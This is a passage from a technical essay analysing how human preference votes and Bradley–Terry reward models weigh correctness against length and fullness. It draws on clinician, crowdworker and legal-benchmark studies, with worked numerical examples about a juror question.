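When clinicians rated one answer as more accurate than the other, they voted for it about 97 percent of the time (61.0 of every 63.1 votes). When they rated one as less harmful, they voted for it 93 percent of the time.

Elhassan and colleagues are more pessimistic, stressing that 39 to 46 percent of votes, depending on the criterion, carry no positive signal about safety. In 19.8 percent, the chosen answer had no advantage on any available criterion, including clinical reasoning and the handling of uncertainty. Both figures are correct, but a tie is not a vote against safety. When a clinician finds two answers equally accurate, the choice has to depend on something else, and the more complete answer may well be the better one. The ties do mean that a large share of votes trains a reward model on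 something other than accuracy.

To find out what else predicted the votes, the team fitted three separate statistical models. One used only the ratings for accuracy and harmlessness. Another used length together with the clinicians' ratings for clarity and completeness. The last used signs of cautious behaviour, such as refusing to answer or referring the patient elsewhere. They scored each with a pseudo-R², which compares the average loss with and without the predictors:

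pseudo-R² = 1 - (loss with predictors)/(loss without predictors)

The loss is the one used to train reward models. Every comparison entered the data twice, once in each order, so the loss without predictors is 0.69, the same as for a coin toss. From this we can calculate the average loss for each set of predictors and the typical (geometric mean) probability that each set gave to the clinician's actual choice.

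| Predictors | Pseudo-R² | Average loss | Typical probability of the actual vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing or referring elsewhere | 0.0002 | 0.69 | 50% |
| Accuracy and harmlessness | 0.551 | 0.31 | 73% |
| Length, clarity and completeness | 0.588 | 0.29 | 75% |
| All of these | 0.731 | 0.19 | 83% |

Elhassan and colleagues call length, clarity and completeness "surface" features and conclude that they outweigh safety. The lead is small, 75 percent against 73, and the label is doubtful because completeness is often a safety matter in medicine, as with the ibuprofen answer that left out late pregnancy. The 0.588 figure combines all three features, so it doesn't measure how much length contributes alone.

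The two sets of predictors also overlap heavily. Their separate pseudo-R² values add up to 1.139, but all the predictors together reach only 0.731, so about 0.41 is common to both sets. Accuracy and harmlessness add 0.14 to the pseudo-R² of length, clarity and completeness, which in turn add 0.18 to that of accuracy and harmlessness. More than half of what these ratings predict about the votes could therefore be credited to either set, and we can't tell which from these data.

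The 97 percent figure also needs caution because the same clinician gave both the vote and the ratings, and someone who has decided that an answer is better may rate it higher on everything. Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) observed something similar in *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard* when they included answers to the wrong question. Crowdworkers correctly marked these answers as irrelevant but also marked them as less factual, though an off-topic statement can be true. In the same study, people who first checked answers for a list of errors gave overall scores that followed those errors more closely than people without a list did. Clinicians who fill in a rating form may therefore weigh accuracy more than annotators who only vote.

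Ratings also leave out any error that the clinician missed. If a clinician overlooks a wrong dose, the comparison may end up among the 36.9 percent of ties, or even among the 61.0 percent in which the chosen answer supposedly had the advantage. This is a real possibility because Elhassan and colleagues found that clinicians agreed less about accuracy than about most other criteria, including harmlessness. The study had no lay annotators, so it can't show whether medical training makes people less susceptible to a well-presented answer.

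The comparison between whole models is the weakest part of the evidence, because clinicians liked the safer model almost as much as the most preferred one. The most preferred model, OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, had harmlessness failures in 18.0 percent of ratings, compared with 7.2 percent for Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, the more conservative model used as a contrast in the paper. But Gemini came second in the same ranking, with a Bradley–Terry score of 0.73 against 0.82. With a gap of 0.09, the leader would be expected to win 52 votes in 100.

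The models also had different tasks. Some interpreted electrocardiograms, where 86.9 percent of answers failed on accuracy, while others handled only text. The paper reports a correlation of -0.61 between models' preference rankings and their harmlessness failure rates, but the scores and rates in its table for twelve models give a correlation of about -0.06, so preference and safety were practically unrelated across these models. Because the tasks differed so much, this is weak evidence of how clinicians choose between two answers to the same question.

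Winning answers were longer on average than losing ones, but longer answers also failed more often, with an accuracy failure rate of 49.6 percent against 24.1 percent for shorter ones. Hard cases may explain both the length and the failures, since they call for longer answers and cause more mistakes, and failures were also more common on longer case descriptions. The harmlessness failure rate was 49.7 percent for longer answers and 22.6 percent for shorter ones, yet no model in the paper's table has a rate above 18.0 percent. The two calculations must count failures differently, so these figures are only safe to use as evidence that longer answers failed more often.

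### Swapping the votes that contradict the ratings

Elhassan and colleagues also tried correcting the votes. Whenever a clinician had preferred one answer but rated the other higher on accuracy or harmlessness, the researchers counted the other answer as the winner, then refitted the Bradley–Terry model. Several cautious models rose in the ranking, and some that were persuasive but clinically weaker fell. The team presents the new order as specific to this mix of tasks, not as a definitive safety ranking.

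Suppose 100 lawyers compare "No." with the fuller wrong answer about jurors, and 60 choose the wrong answer, so it scores 0.41 higher. If 20 of those 60 knew it was less accurate but liked its clarity, switching their votes to "No." would leave 40 for the wrong answer and 60 for the correct one. The correct answer would then score 0.41 higher.

But the clinicians voted against their own accuracy ratings only 2.1 percent of the time, far less often than 20 in 100. At that rate, the rule would swap about two votes, leaving 58 to 42, and the wrong answer would still lead by 0.32. The other 58 lawyers who chose the wrong answer would have rated it at least as accurate as the correct one, so the rule would not change their votes. It can only correct votes from annotators who notice an error and choose the answer anyway.

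The rule is also crude because it ignores the size of the difference, so a one-point deficit on harmlessness overrides a three-point lead on accuracy. The swapped vote then contradicts the accuracy ratings by a wider margin than the original vote contradicted the harmlessness ratings. Based on the contradiction rates, the rule would swap between 4.0 and 6.1 percent of the rated votes, depending on how often both contradictions occur in the same comparison.

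### Errors that annotators don't notice

Measuring missed errors requires a second, more careful reading of the same material. Hosking and colleagues asked crowdworkers to mark whether answers contained various kinds of error, including factual ones, and to check facts on Wikipedia or Google. The researchers then carefully marked a sample of 300 themselves. The answers were news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides from 2023 models. The models had hidden instructions to write in either a cautious, uncertain style or an assertive, persuasive one.

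| Tone | Answers with factual errors, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers | Crowdworkers' rate as a share of the researchers' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% | 57% |
| Default | 4.3% | 20.3% | 21% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% | 9% |

The crowdworkers found the most factual errors in the cautious answers and the fewest in the assertive ones, the reverse of the true order. This comparison excludes answers in which the model refused the request.

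The last column roughly estimates the share of errors that crowdworkers detected. The estimate is probably too high, because some of their marks may have been false alarms. For assertive answers, they reported about one error for every eleven that the researchers found. The researchers' marks are an imperfect standard too, because they covered only a sample and the researchers were not specialists in every topic. But the researchers would have to be wrong about most of the errors they marked to account for a gap this large.

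This experiment didn't separate tone from fullness. Hosking and colleagues noticed that the cautious answers tended to be shorter and made fewer claims that could be wrong, which fits the earlier arithmetic of claims and errors. Crowdworkers trusted these answers least, but perhaps only because of the hesitant wording. A terse "No." is short without being hesitant, so we can't predict from this experiment how they would have judged it.

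Overall quality scores show the same pattern as the error marks. A separate group of crowdworkers scored each answer from 1 to 5 by their own standards, and more assertive answers got higher scores, with a correlation of 0.68. In an earlier round with 900 answers, refusing a reasonable request lowered the score most. Factual errors lowered it much less, even counting only those the crowdworkers had noticed. Longer answers scored better until they became repetitive. The reported rate of factual errors was higher for both short and long answers than for those in between, so brevity did little to make people trust an answer.

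### Longer explanations and confidence

A clean test of whether people favor fuller answers for their appearance must lengthen the explanation without changing the conclusion. Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment in *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, later published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* (UC Irvine, 2025). They showed 179 people in the United States questions with a language model's answers and asked how likely each answer was to be correct. Some questions were multiple choice, on subjects most participants had never studied, and others were trivia.

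Each answer came in three lengths. The long version had a full explanation, with a median of 64 to 115 words depending on the model. The short version had 24 to 34 words. The bare version had about nine and gave no reasons, as in "I am sure that the answer is [A]." Each length also came in three degrees of stated certainty, from "not sure" to "sure", and different participants saw different versions of the same question. The underlying answer stayed the same, so the length of the explanation did not affect its accuracy.

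Participants were more confident in answers with short explanations than in bare ones, and more confident still when the explanations were long, with strong evidence for both differences. This added confidence would have been justified if the explanations had helped them tell right answers from wrong ones. To test this, Steyvers and colleagues measured how often a participant gave a random correct answer a higher probability of being right than a random incorrect one. Guessing gives 50 percent. Participants scored 57 percent with the bare versions and 54 percent with the long ones, and the analysis favoured no real difference between the two.

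The explanations could have carried more information than they did. In a companion experiment with ordinary explanations, participants scored about 59 to 60 percent on the same measure, while the models' internal probabilities for their own answers scored 75 to 78 percent. Participants responded sensibly to changes in wording, and "I am not sure" lowered their confidence a good deal. They also became better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the team kept only the cases in which the stated certainty matched the model's internal probability, whereas extra length did not help them.

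Participants also had little knowledge of their own to draw on. They could change the model's answers to the multiple-choice questions, but they kept them 82 percent of the time. When they changed an answer, they were right 33 percent of the time, while the model had been right on 39 percent of those questions.

The longer explanations included reasons, so this is not strictly length bias, which would require identical content. But the reasons had much the same effect as padding on readers who couldn't judge them. Participants judged one answer at a time rather than choosing between two, and the models (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o) are long out of date. Newer models are right more often, so trusting their explanations is safer on average, but that doesn't make readers better at spotting a wrong explanation.

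An earlier experiment, *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (2023), suggests that evidence from outside the model can have a similar effect. People judged whether claims were true, with retrieved text, a model's explanation, both or neither. With neither, they were guessing, and their confidence was appropriately low. With help, their average confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 was above 0.6 even when their judgement was wrong. Retrieved text made them more confident than a model's explanation did, both when they were right and when they were wrong. The correlation between time taken and accuracy was only 0.10, so asking annotators to slow down is unlikely to raise the error-detection rate much.

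## What the comparisons reveal about correctness

A reward model's training data record which answer won each comparison, but not whether the annotator noticed an error in the losing answer. How much the model can learn about correctness therefore depends on which answers the annotators compared and how often they caught the errors.

### Comparing two correct answers

In specialist fields, annotators often compare two correct answers, such as "No." and the fuller correct answer about jurors. A reward model can't learn from these votes what correctness is worth, for the following reasons:

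1. A comparison carries information only about properties on which the two answers differ, because the Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between their scores.
2. When both answers are correct, they do not differ in correctness.
3. So a comparison between two correct answers carries no information about the value of correctness, and neither do a million of them.

To put this in numbers, suppose that a reward model scores answers on two properties:

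score = a × correct + b × fuller

Suppose a reward model scores each answer as a × correct + b × fuller, where "correct" is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and "fuller" is 1 for a fuller answer and 0 for a terse one. The fuller correct answer scores a + b and the terse correct answer, "No.", scores a, so the gap is b whatever the value of a. If 80 of 100 annotators choose the fuller answer, b is 1.39. A reward model with a = 5 fits these choices perfectly, but so does one with a = 0, which gives correctness no weight, or a = -5, which scores wrong answers above correct ones.

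Bower and Balzano (2020), in *Preference Modeling with Context-Dependent Salient Features*, prove a general rule for scores that are weighted sums of properties. Even unlimited votes determine all the weights only if the differences between paired answers on those properties span every dimension. A terse correct answer and a fuller correct one differ by 0 in correctness and 1 in fullness, so repeating that pair never adds the correctness dimension. A fuller correct answer and a terse wrong one differ by 1 in both, so votes on that pair determine only the sum of the two weights, a + b. If 90 of 100 annotators choose the correct answer, the sum is 2.20, but the answer may have won entirely because it was correct or entirely because it was fuller. Votes on both kinds of pair would determine a and b separately.

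*ResponseRank* (2025) notes that scores are comparable only when similar training comparisons connect the items or features being scored. If annotators compared correct answers only with correct ones and wrong answers only with wrong ones, their votes would produce two separate rankings. Nothing in the data would show whether the correct answers belong above the wrong ones.

Step 2 is the weakest in practice. Long answers contain many claims, and two answers with the same correct conclusion can differ in their details. In the study by Elhassan and colleagues, most votes went to the answer the clinician had rated more accurate, so those votes carried information about accuracy.

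If few pairs differ in correctness, though, the estimate of its value will be rough. Suppose developers collect 10,000 votes. Of these, 9,900 are between two correct answers, and 80 percent of them go to the fuller one. The other 100 are between a correct answer and an equally full wrong one, and 85 go to the correct one. The 95 percent confidence interval for b, the value of fullness, runs from 1.34 to 1.44, but the interval for a, the value of correctness, runs from 1.2 to 2.3.

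Correctness can also vary in the data, but nearly always together with some other quality. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, tested this with UltraFeedback, a public dataset that rates each answer separately for truthfulness and for following instructions. They generated the preferences from a fixed rule that gave truthfulness a quarter of the weight and instruction-following three quarters, which ruled out missed errors. They then trained reward models on sets of pairs in which the two ratings were correlated to different degrees.

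| Correlation in the training data | Accuracy on new pairs like the training pairs | Accuracy on new pairs where the ratings tend to conflict |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 67.6% | 57.8% |

The correlation barely affected accuracy on pairs that resembled the training data, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the problem. On pairs where the ratings tended to conflict, accuracy fell towards chance, which is 50 percent. The correlation in the full UltraFeedback dataset is 0.63, so the row for 0.6 is close to what developers would get without changing the dataset.

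### When annotators miss the error

To learn how correctness weighs against fullness, a reward model needs pairs such as "No." and the fuller wrong answer. Assume that annotators who notice the error always reject the wrong answer. The rest see nothing wrong with it and vote as they would between two correct answers, so 80 percent of them choose the fuller one. Write d for the error-detection rate and p for that 80 percent:

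share choosing "No." = d + (1-d) × (1-p)

If 70 of 100 annotators notice the error, those 70 and 6 of the other 30 choose "No.", for a total of 76. The gap a - b is then ln(76/24) = 1.15, so a is 2.54. If only 30 notice, 44 choose "No.", the gap is -0.24, and a is 1.15.

| Annotators who notice the error | Votes for "No." in 100 | Score of "No." minus score of the wrong answer | Implied value of a |
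|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20 | -1.39 | 0 |
| 10% | 28 | -0.94 | 0.44 |
| 30% | 44 | -0.24 | 1.15 |
| 50% | 60 | 0.41 | 1.79 |
| 70% | 76 | 1.15 | 2.54 |
| 90% | 92 | 2.44 | 3.83 |

If raters notice the error 30 percent of the time, a is positive, so the reward model gives credit for correctness. It still scores the false answer above the true one because it gives more credit for fullness. If raters never notice the error, a is 0. Votes between two correct answers leave a undetermined, but these votes are worse because they are evidence that correctness is worth nothing.

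The two answers tie when "No." gets half the votes. Setting the share to 0.5 and solving for d gives the threshold:

d = (p - 0.5)/p

Suppose 80 percent of annotators prefer the fuller of two correct answers. If the fuller answer contains an error, annotators who notice it choose the terse correct answer, and the rest choose as if both were correct, then the wrong answer scores higher when fewer than 37.5 percent notice. This threshold is 17 percent if 60 percent of annotators prefer the fuller of two correct answers, and 44 percent if 90 percent do. It never exceeds 50 percent, so the terse correct answer does not score lower if at least half of annotators notice the error.

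Detection rates can fall on either side of this threshold. In Hosking and colleagues' study, crowdworkers were probably above it for cautious answers but far below it for assertive ones. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites a study in which people missed more than half of the critical errors in model-written summaries, even with no time limit. Those people were checking single texts. It is easier to notice that one answer says "No" and another says "Yes", so detection is probably more likely to fall below the threshold for false details than for false conclusions.

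The calculation assumes that annotators who notice an error always reject the answer. This is close to what the clinicians did, since they rarely voted against their own accuracy ratings. The calculation leaves out false alarms, in which an annotator mistakes a true statement for an error. These would probably help the terse answer, because a fuller answer contains more statements that an annotator could wrongly judge false.

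Developers sometimes ask several people to judge each pair and keep the majority choice. With five independent annotators and a detection rate of 70 percent, the majority picks "No." 91 percent of the time, up from 76 percent with one annotator. At a detection rate of 30 percent, the majority picks it only 39 percent of the time, down from 44 percent with one annotator. Extra annotators therefore improve the labels only when the detection rate is above the threshold, and make them worse when it is below.

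### Three pairs that no single score can fit

The next comparison pairs the fuller correct answer about jurors with the fuller wrong one. Annotators who notice the error choose the correct answer. The rest have no reason to prefer either, so we assume they choose at random. The correct answer then gets 85 votes in 100 if 70 percent of annotators notice the error, and 65 if 30 percent do. Both answers are fuller, so the gap between them is *a*.

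| Annotators who notice the error | a, from "No." against the fuller wrong answer | a, from the fuller correct answer against the fuller wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.73 |
| 30% | 1.15 | 0.62 |

The value of correctness differs between the two columns, even though the annotators, the error and the detection rate are the same. When "No." beats the fuller wrong answer, the formula counts the win as overcoming a 1.39-point disadvantage among all voters. But the annotators who noticed the error ignored fullness, so "No." had no disadvantage with them.

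A more elaborate score, such as one with a bonus for being both correct and fuller, would not help, because under any single score the gap between the two fuller answers must equal the sum of the gaps on either side of "No." At a detection rate of 70 percent, those two gaps add up to 2.54, but the votes on the two fuller answers imply a gap of 1.73. With equal numbers of votes on each pair, the best-fitting scores predict 76, 72 and 89 votes per 100, while the actual counts are 80, 76 and 85.

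Real comparisons can break the rule in the same direction. Bower and Balzano cite a study in which people judged which of two legislative districts was more compact. District A beat district B every time, and B beat C 67 percent of the time, so A should have beaten C nearly always, but it did so only 70 percent of the time. They argue that people compare two things on whichever features stand out in that pair and ignore the rest. An error that doesn't stand out would then have no effect on the vote, as the calculation above assumes.

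An error of four votes in 100 may seem harmless, but it can change which answer scores higher. Suppose that 40 percent of annotators notice the error, which is above the threshold of 37.5 percent:

| Comparison | Actual votes in 100 | Votes predicted by the best-fitting scores |
|---|---|---|
| Fuller correct answer over "No." | 80 | 76 |
| "No." over the fuller wrong answer | 52 | 48 |
| Fuller correct answer over the fuller wrong answer | 70 | 74 |

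Most annotators chose "No." over the wrong answer, but the reward model scores the wrong answer higher.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove a theorem that explains this. With unlimited votes spread evenly over all pairs, Bradley–Terry scores rank answers by their Borda count, which is each answer's average share of the vote against all the others. "No." gets 20 percent against the fuller correct answer and 52 percent against the wrong one, averaging 36. The wrong answer gets 30 and 48, averaging 39. It scores higher because it loses less heavily to the fuller correct answer, since many annotators can't tell the two apart. With all three pairs in the data, "No." needs a detection rate of about 43 percent, rather than 37.5, to score higher than the wrong answer.

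### Hidden differences among annotators

Siththaranjan and colleagues use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects a vote but is missing from the reward model's input, such as whether the annotator noticed an error, or the annotator's training, taste and purpose in asking. Fitting one Bradley–Terry model treats all such differences as noise around a single agreed ranking (*How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, 2026).

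Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and asks them which answers they prefer. Most of the students come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US grant for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. This helps the majority slightly but deprives poorer students of information they badly need. A chatbot could learn to omit a warning about late pregnancy from an answer about ibuprofen in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues also prove that no method can always recover an answer's average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited votes, because each vote shows which answer a person preferred but not how much it mattered.

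The people who ask specialist questions may also differ from those who ask general ones. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example of medical experts who ask about niche topics and like the jargon-filled answers they receive. A reward model trained on the experts' votes gets little evidence of what a patient asking the same question would prefer.

Collecting more votes from each annotator would help separate some of these explanations. Suppose 44 of 100 annotators choose "No." over the fuller wrong answer. It may be that 30 always notice the error and the other 70 each choose "No." a fifth of the time. Or all 100 may be alike, each choosing "No." with a probability of 44 percent. A single vote per person looks the same in either case. If everyone votes twice, without remembering the first vote, about 33 will choose "No." both times in the first case, but only about 19 in the second. Saravanan,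 Salla and Kota (2026) prove in *What Does Disagreement Mean?* that repeated votes by the same people can measure lasting disagreement in this way and that anonymous single votes can't. Few datasets include such repeats.

Annotators can also rank three or more answers. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) reports a proof that pairwise votes can't identify hidden types of annotator and that longer rankings are necessary. Given the three answers about jurors, an annotator who notices the error will rank the wrong answer last, while one who misses it will usually rank "No." last.

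Developers could then fit a separate score for each group, as *MiCRo* (2025) does with a mixture of Bradley–Terry models. Two scores would fit all the juror votes almost exactly, one with a very large a for the annotators who notice the error and one with a = 0 for those who don't. But the developers would still have to decide which score to train the policy on. They would need outside information, such as the annotators' qualifications or a reference answer, because the votes alone don't show that the group with the large a is the one that knows the law.

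Siththaranjan and colleagues propose estimating a range of scores for each answer instead of a single number. They tested this on a dataset that mixes votes for the more helpful answer with votes for the less harmful one, without labels to distinguish them. In one version of the method, the text of the question and answer explained 89 percent of the variation in scores for the helpfulness votes alone and 77 percent for the harmlessness votes alone, but 53 percent for the mixture, so the method detected the hidden difference. In another version, ranking answers by the low end of the range rather than the average reduced the share of cases in which a harmful answer outscored a safe one from 32.1 to 13.4 percent, with no loss of accuracy on ordinary questions.

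Some annotators reject the fuller wrong answer about jurors outright, so its scores should range widely. Scoring each answer by the low end of its range could then put this one below "No." even if most annotators miss the error. But this method would also penalise a correct answer that some people dislike for its tone or length. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) proves that pairwise votes alone cannot determine both the average and the spread of the scores, so the width of the range is uncertain too. The paper solves this by adding judgements of single answers against two fixed standards.

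### What the language model already knows

A reward model may recognise errors that the annotators missed, because developers build it from a language model that has already learned many facts from text before training on the votes.

To reward correctness, a model must be able to tell whether an answer is correct and give that enough weight. Earlier training on text can provide the ability, but the weight depends on the annotators' votes. A reward model that has learned the rule about jurors will still score the wrong answer above "No." if its annotators rarely noticed such errors. It could even learn to penalise only obvious errors, since that would predict the votes best.

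The objection is strongest if the weight a reward model gives to correctness carries over between subjects. Annotators may catch most errors in easy questions, so the model could learn from those comparisons to score false answers lower. It could then do the same in law or medicine, where it can detect errors that the annotators miss. The argument so far doesn't rule this out, so it has to be tested.

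*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) includes a test with 475 factual questions from real users. For each question, a reward model has to pick the one accurate answer out of four, so random guessing would score about 25 percent. Two language models had to agree on which answers were accurate.

| Model | Type | Accuracy on factual questions |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Trained reward model | 84.6% |
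| Claude Opus 4 | General model asked to judge | 82.7% |
| Malik and colleagues' model, built on Llama 3.1 70B | Trained reward model | 81.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | General model asked to judge | 75.5% |
| Malik and colleagues' model, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Trained reward model | 74.3% |
| Skywork-Reward, built on Llama 3.1 8B | Trained reward model | 69.9% |

Preference training does not prevent a model from recognising false answers. Of the two models from Malik and colleagues, the one built on a larger starting model does better, probably because the larger model knows more facts. The two Skywork models start from models of the same family and size, but their scores differ by almost 15 points, so the preference data and training method matter too. When Malik and colleagues compared two preference datasets, one was better for factual questions and the other for safety and staying on topic.

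*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) examined 20 suspicious questions from this set and judged about half to be mislabelled. In one, about a pocket computer from 1984, the answer labelled accurate contained invented technical specifications. Ten bad labels out of 475 would change a score by about two points at most, but the audit may have missed others.

A more important limitation is that the factual questions were not designed to set correctness against fullness. Many of the wrong answers came from models instructed to include subtle errors, so they may well be about as full as the correct ones. If so, a high score shows that a is positive, but not that it is larger than b. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a more suitable test, the hard split of an older benchmark, RM-Bench, in which the wrong answer is longer or more heavily formatted than the correct one.

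Malik and colleagues include a small set of questions that comes closer to this, such as "Name a color of the rainbow." A reward model has to score every correct answer above every wrong one. It earns further credit if the gap between correct and wrong answers is larger than the gap between the best and worst correct answers. In the juror example, the two correct answers are 1.39 apart. If 70 percent of annotators notice the error, "No." scores only 1.15 above the wrong answer, so the model misses the further credit even though it ranks all three answers correctly. More than 75 percent would have to notice the error for the model to earn it. The leading models scored between 67 and 91 on this set, but these scores combine both criteria, so they don't show how often each model met the stricter one.

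A reward model can also pick the correct answer for the wrong reason. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) describes a reward model that preferred "The Declaration of Independence was signed on August 2, 1776." to "July 4, 1776." The preference reversed when the researchers added a warning to the correct answer that it might be harmful or misleading, and a phrase to the wrong one calling it helpful and safe. They describe such changes as preserving the meaning, which is debatable, because a warning that an answer may be misleading is a reason to trust it less. But the original preference is weak evidence that the model recognized the correct date. The correct answer was a full sentence and the wrong one was a bare date, so the model could have preferred the correct one only because it was fuller.

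*Beyond Correctness* (2026) takes a more favourable view of error detection, concluding that reward models that output a single score mainly learn to detect errors. Four such models agreed with human experts only 52.7 percent of the time on 1,800 pairs of creative texts that were free of obvious errors and similar in length. The conclusion doesn't follow, because the test removed differences in length along with the errors, and losing either cue could have brought the models down to chance. Two of the four also have almost identical English results in every genre, which looks like a copying mistake in the table.

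Votes for fullness should carry over to new questions more easily than votes for correctness, because a reward model can recognise a longer answer on any subject, while learning that a particular claim about jurors is false doesn't help it judge an answer about drug doses. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, found evidence of this. They trained a small reward model 25 times on different subsets of the same votes, then compared its predictions for each pair of answers with and without that pair in the training data. On unseen pairs, the model relied too much on simple cues such as length and whether the answer complied with the request. Their starting model had only a billion parameters, and a model that small has learned relatively few facts, but they reached the same conclusions with a larger one from the same family.

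### Reference answers in law

If reward models already contained the knowledge they needed and their scores reflected it, giving them the correct answer would make little difference. Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this in *LEGALREWARDBENCH* on 1,331 pairs of answers to questions about Chinese law, with tasks ranging from reciting statutes to drafting indictments. (Franzone and colleagues have a separate legal benchmark of the same name.) For each question, people with legal training wrote a rubric based on a reference answer. The team then scored the answers with fixed rules or a language model, law students checked which answer in each pair was better, and the team kept only the pairs where the students' judgments matched the scores.

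| Judge | Accuracy without the reference answer | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 86.9% | 91.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 80.5% | 88.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 80.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.8% | 86.1% |
| GPT-4o | 74.6% | 79.3% |

Giving GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.7 a reference answer removed about two fifths of their mistakes. GPT-5.2 gained most on tasks such as predicting the sentence or outcome of a case, where its accuracy rose from 78.9 to 93.9 percent. These are general language models that compare two answers on request, not reward models trained on votes, so their mistakes probably came from missing legal knowledge rather than from giving it the wrong weight. But a reference answer also shows what a complete answer should cover, and the rubrics drew on the same reference answers, so some of the improvement may come from information about what the graders were looking for.

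The benchmark does not test whether a terse correct answer can beat a fuller wrong one. The better answers averaged 643 in length, compared with 482 for the worse ones (the paper does not give the unit), so a judge that favoured longer answers would have had an advantage. The difference was small for questions of legal knowledge (450 to 436) but large for decisions (648 to 346). Outside the writing tasks, the questions also asked for an analysis before the final answer, which leaves little room for a one-word answer.

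Huang and colleagues then trained their own legal reward models on up to 39,000 pairs of answers. GPT-5.2 chose the better answer in each pair by comparing both with a reference, so the chosen and rejected answers differed in correctness much more reliably than they do in ordinary votes.

| Method | Starting from Qwen3-8B | Starting from Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Asked to judge, with no extra training | 75.7% | 65.8% |
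| Bradley–Terry training on 39,000 pairs | 73.0% | 72.6% |
| Training to write a judgement, on the same pairs | 79.0% | 70.8% |
| Asked to judge, with the reference answer | 82.3% | 71.1% |

Qwen3-8B did worse with Bradley–Terry training on legal pairs than with no training, and the reference answer helped it most. Huang and colleagues conclude that turning legal data into preference pairs is not enough to produce a good legal reward model. But the same training raised the older Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy by almost 7 points, slightly more than the reference answer did. Good comparisons can evidently help a weaker model make better use of what it has already learned.

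In another comparison, the starting model made a larger difference than preference training. Two of the reward models Huang and colleagues tested belong to the same Skywork series, and Malik and colleagues also tested both on factual questions.

| Starting model | Legal accuracy before preference training | Legal accuracy of the Skywork reward model | Accuracy of the same reward model on Malik and colleagues' factual questions |
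|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.4% | 70.9% | 84.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 75.7% | 78.1% | 79.9% |

Each model scored about 3 points higher in law with Skywork's preference training, but the Qwen version was still more than 7 points ahead of the Llama version. The Llama version did better on the factual questions, which were not about Chinese law. Alibaba, a Chinese company, develops Qwen, so the most likely explanation is that Qwen had learned more Chinese law before preference training.

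## Telling completeness from length in a reward model

A reward model without enough legal knowledge to tell whether an answer about jurors is complete can still score it by its length. If annotators vote for complete answers, and complete answers are usually longer, a model that scores length will match most of their votes, but it will also reward padding.

### Why length is easier to learn

Length only weakly predicts which answer is preferred. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) calculated how often the longer answer won in three datasets. It won 55.7 percent of human comparisons of WebGPT answers, 59.6 percent of comparisons of technical answers from Stack Exchange (where upvotes decide the winner), and 63.1 percent of comparisons in a set of conversations with machine-generated labels.

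Reward models trained on these datasets depended on length much more than that. When each model scored eight answers to the same question, the correlation between score and length averaged 0.72 for WebGPT, 0.55 for Stack Exchange and 0.67 for the conversations. A correlation of 0.72 means length accounts for about half the variation in the scores.

To find out why, Singhal and colleagues followed individual training pairs through several passes over the data. On most pairs the gap between the two scores stayed near zero, so the model had hardly learned to predict which answer the annotators chose. When it did predict with confidence, it nearly always favoured the longer answer, even if the annotators had chosen the shorter one. This is probably because length, like fullness in general, can be recognised on any subject.

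Swapping the question changes whether an answer is complete without changing its length, so it can help separate the two. In *Disentangling Length Bias In Preference Learning Via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained reward models on votes from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations, then replaced each test question with an empty one or one from another pair. No answer is complete for a question it doesn't address, so a model that scored only completeness should have had to guess. The models still kept the same preference in more than 85 percent of pairs, and nearly all of them matched over 60 percent of the votes. Clear writing, which is recognisable without the question, may explain some of that agreement. But the longer answer had won 59.8 percent of the test pairs, so length alone could account for most of it.

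### The same content at two lengths

To measure length bias, the difference in score caused by length alone, developers need pairs that ordinary votes rarely supply. For the juror question, one more invented answer is enough, as long as the fuller correct answer but with no more to tell the reader than "No.":

| Answer | Words | Content |
|---|---|---|
| "No." | 1 | Conclusion |
| "No. Jurors need not be excused after they see pre-trial publicity." | 11 | Conclusion |
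| "No. Judges can usually address prejudice through directions to the jury." | 11 | Conclusion and remedy |

The second answer is longer than the first but has the same content, and the third changes the content without changing the length. If 80 of 100 annotators prefer the fuller correct answer to "No.", the score increases from first to second and from second to third must add up to 1.39, but those votes don't determine how much comes from each. One reward model could score the three answers 0, 0.20 and 1.39, another could score them 0, 1.20 and 1.39, and both would fit the votes perfectly. The second model scores the answer that restates the question nearly as high as the one that names the remedy.

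Such pairs are hard to write well, because restating the question may make an answer slightly clearer and cutting a long answer often loses something. Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, once with the losing answer longer and once with the winning answer longer, while keeping the meaning similar. Most of the ordinary reward models were right no more than 60 percent of the time on these pairs, and only about half the time when the question set a word limit that one of the two answers broke. So length affected the models' scores even when the question didn't mention it, yet the models couldn't apply a stated limit.

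### A reward for length alone

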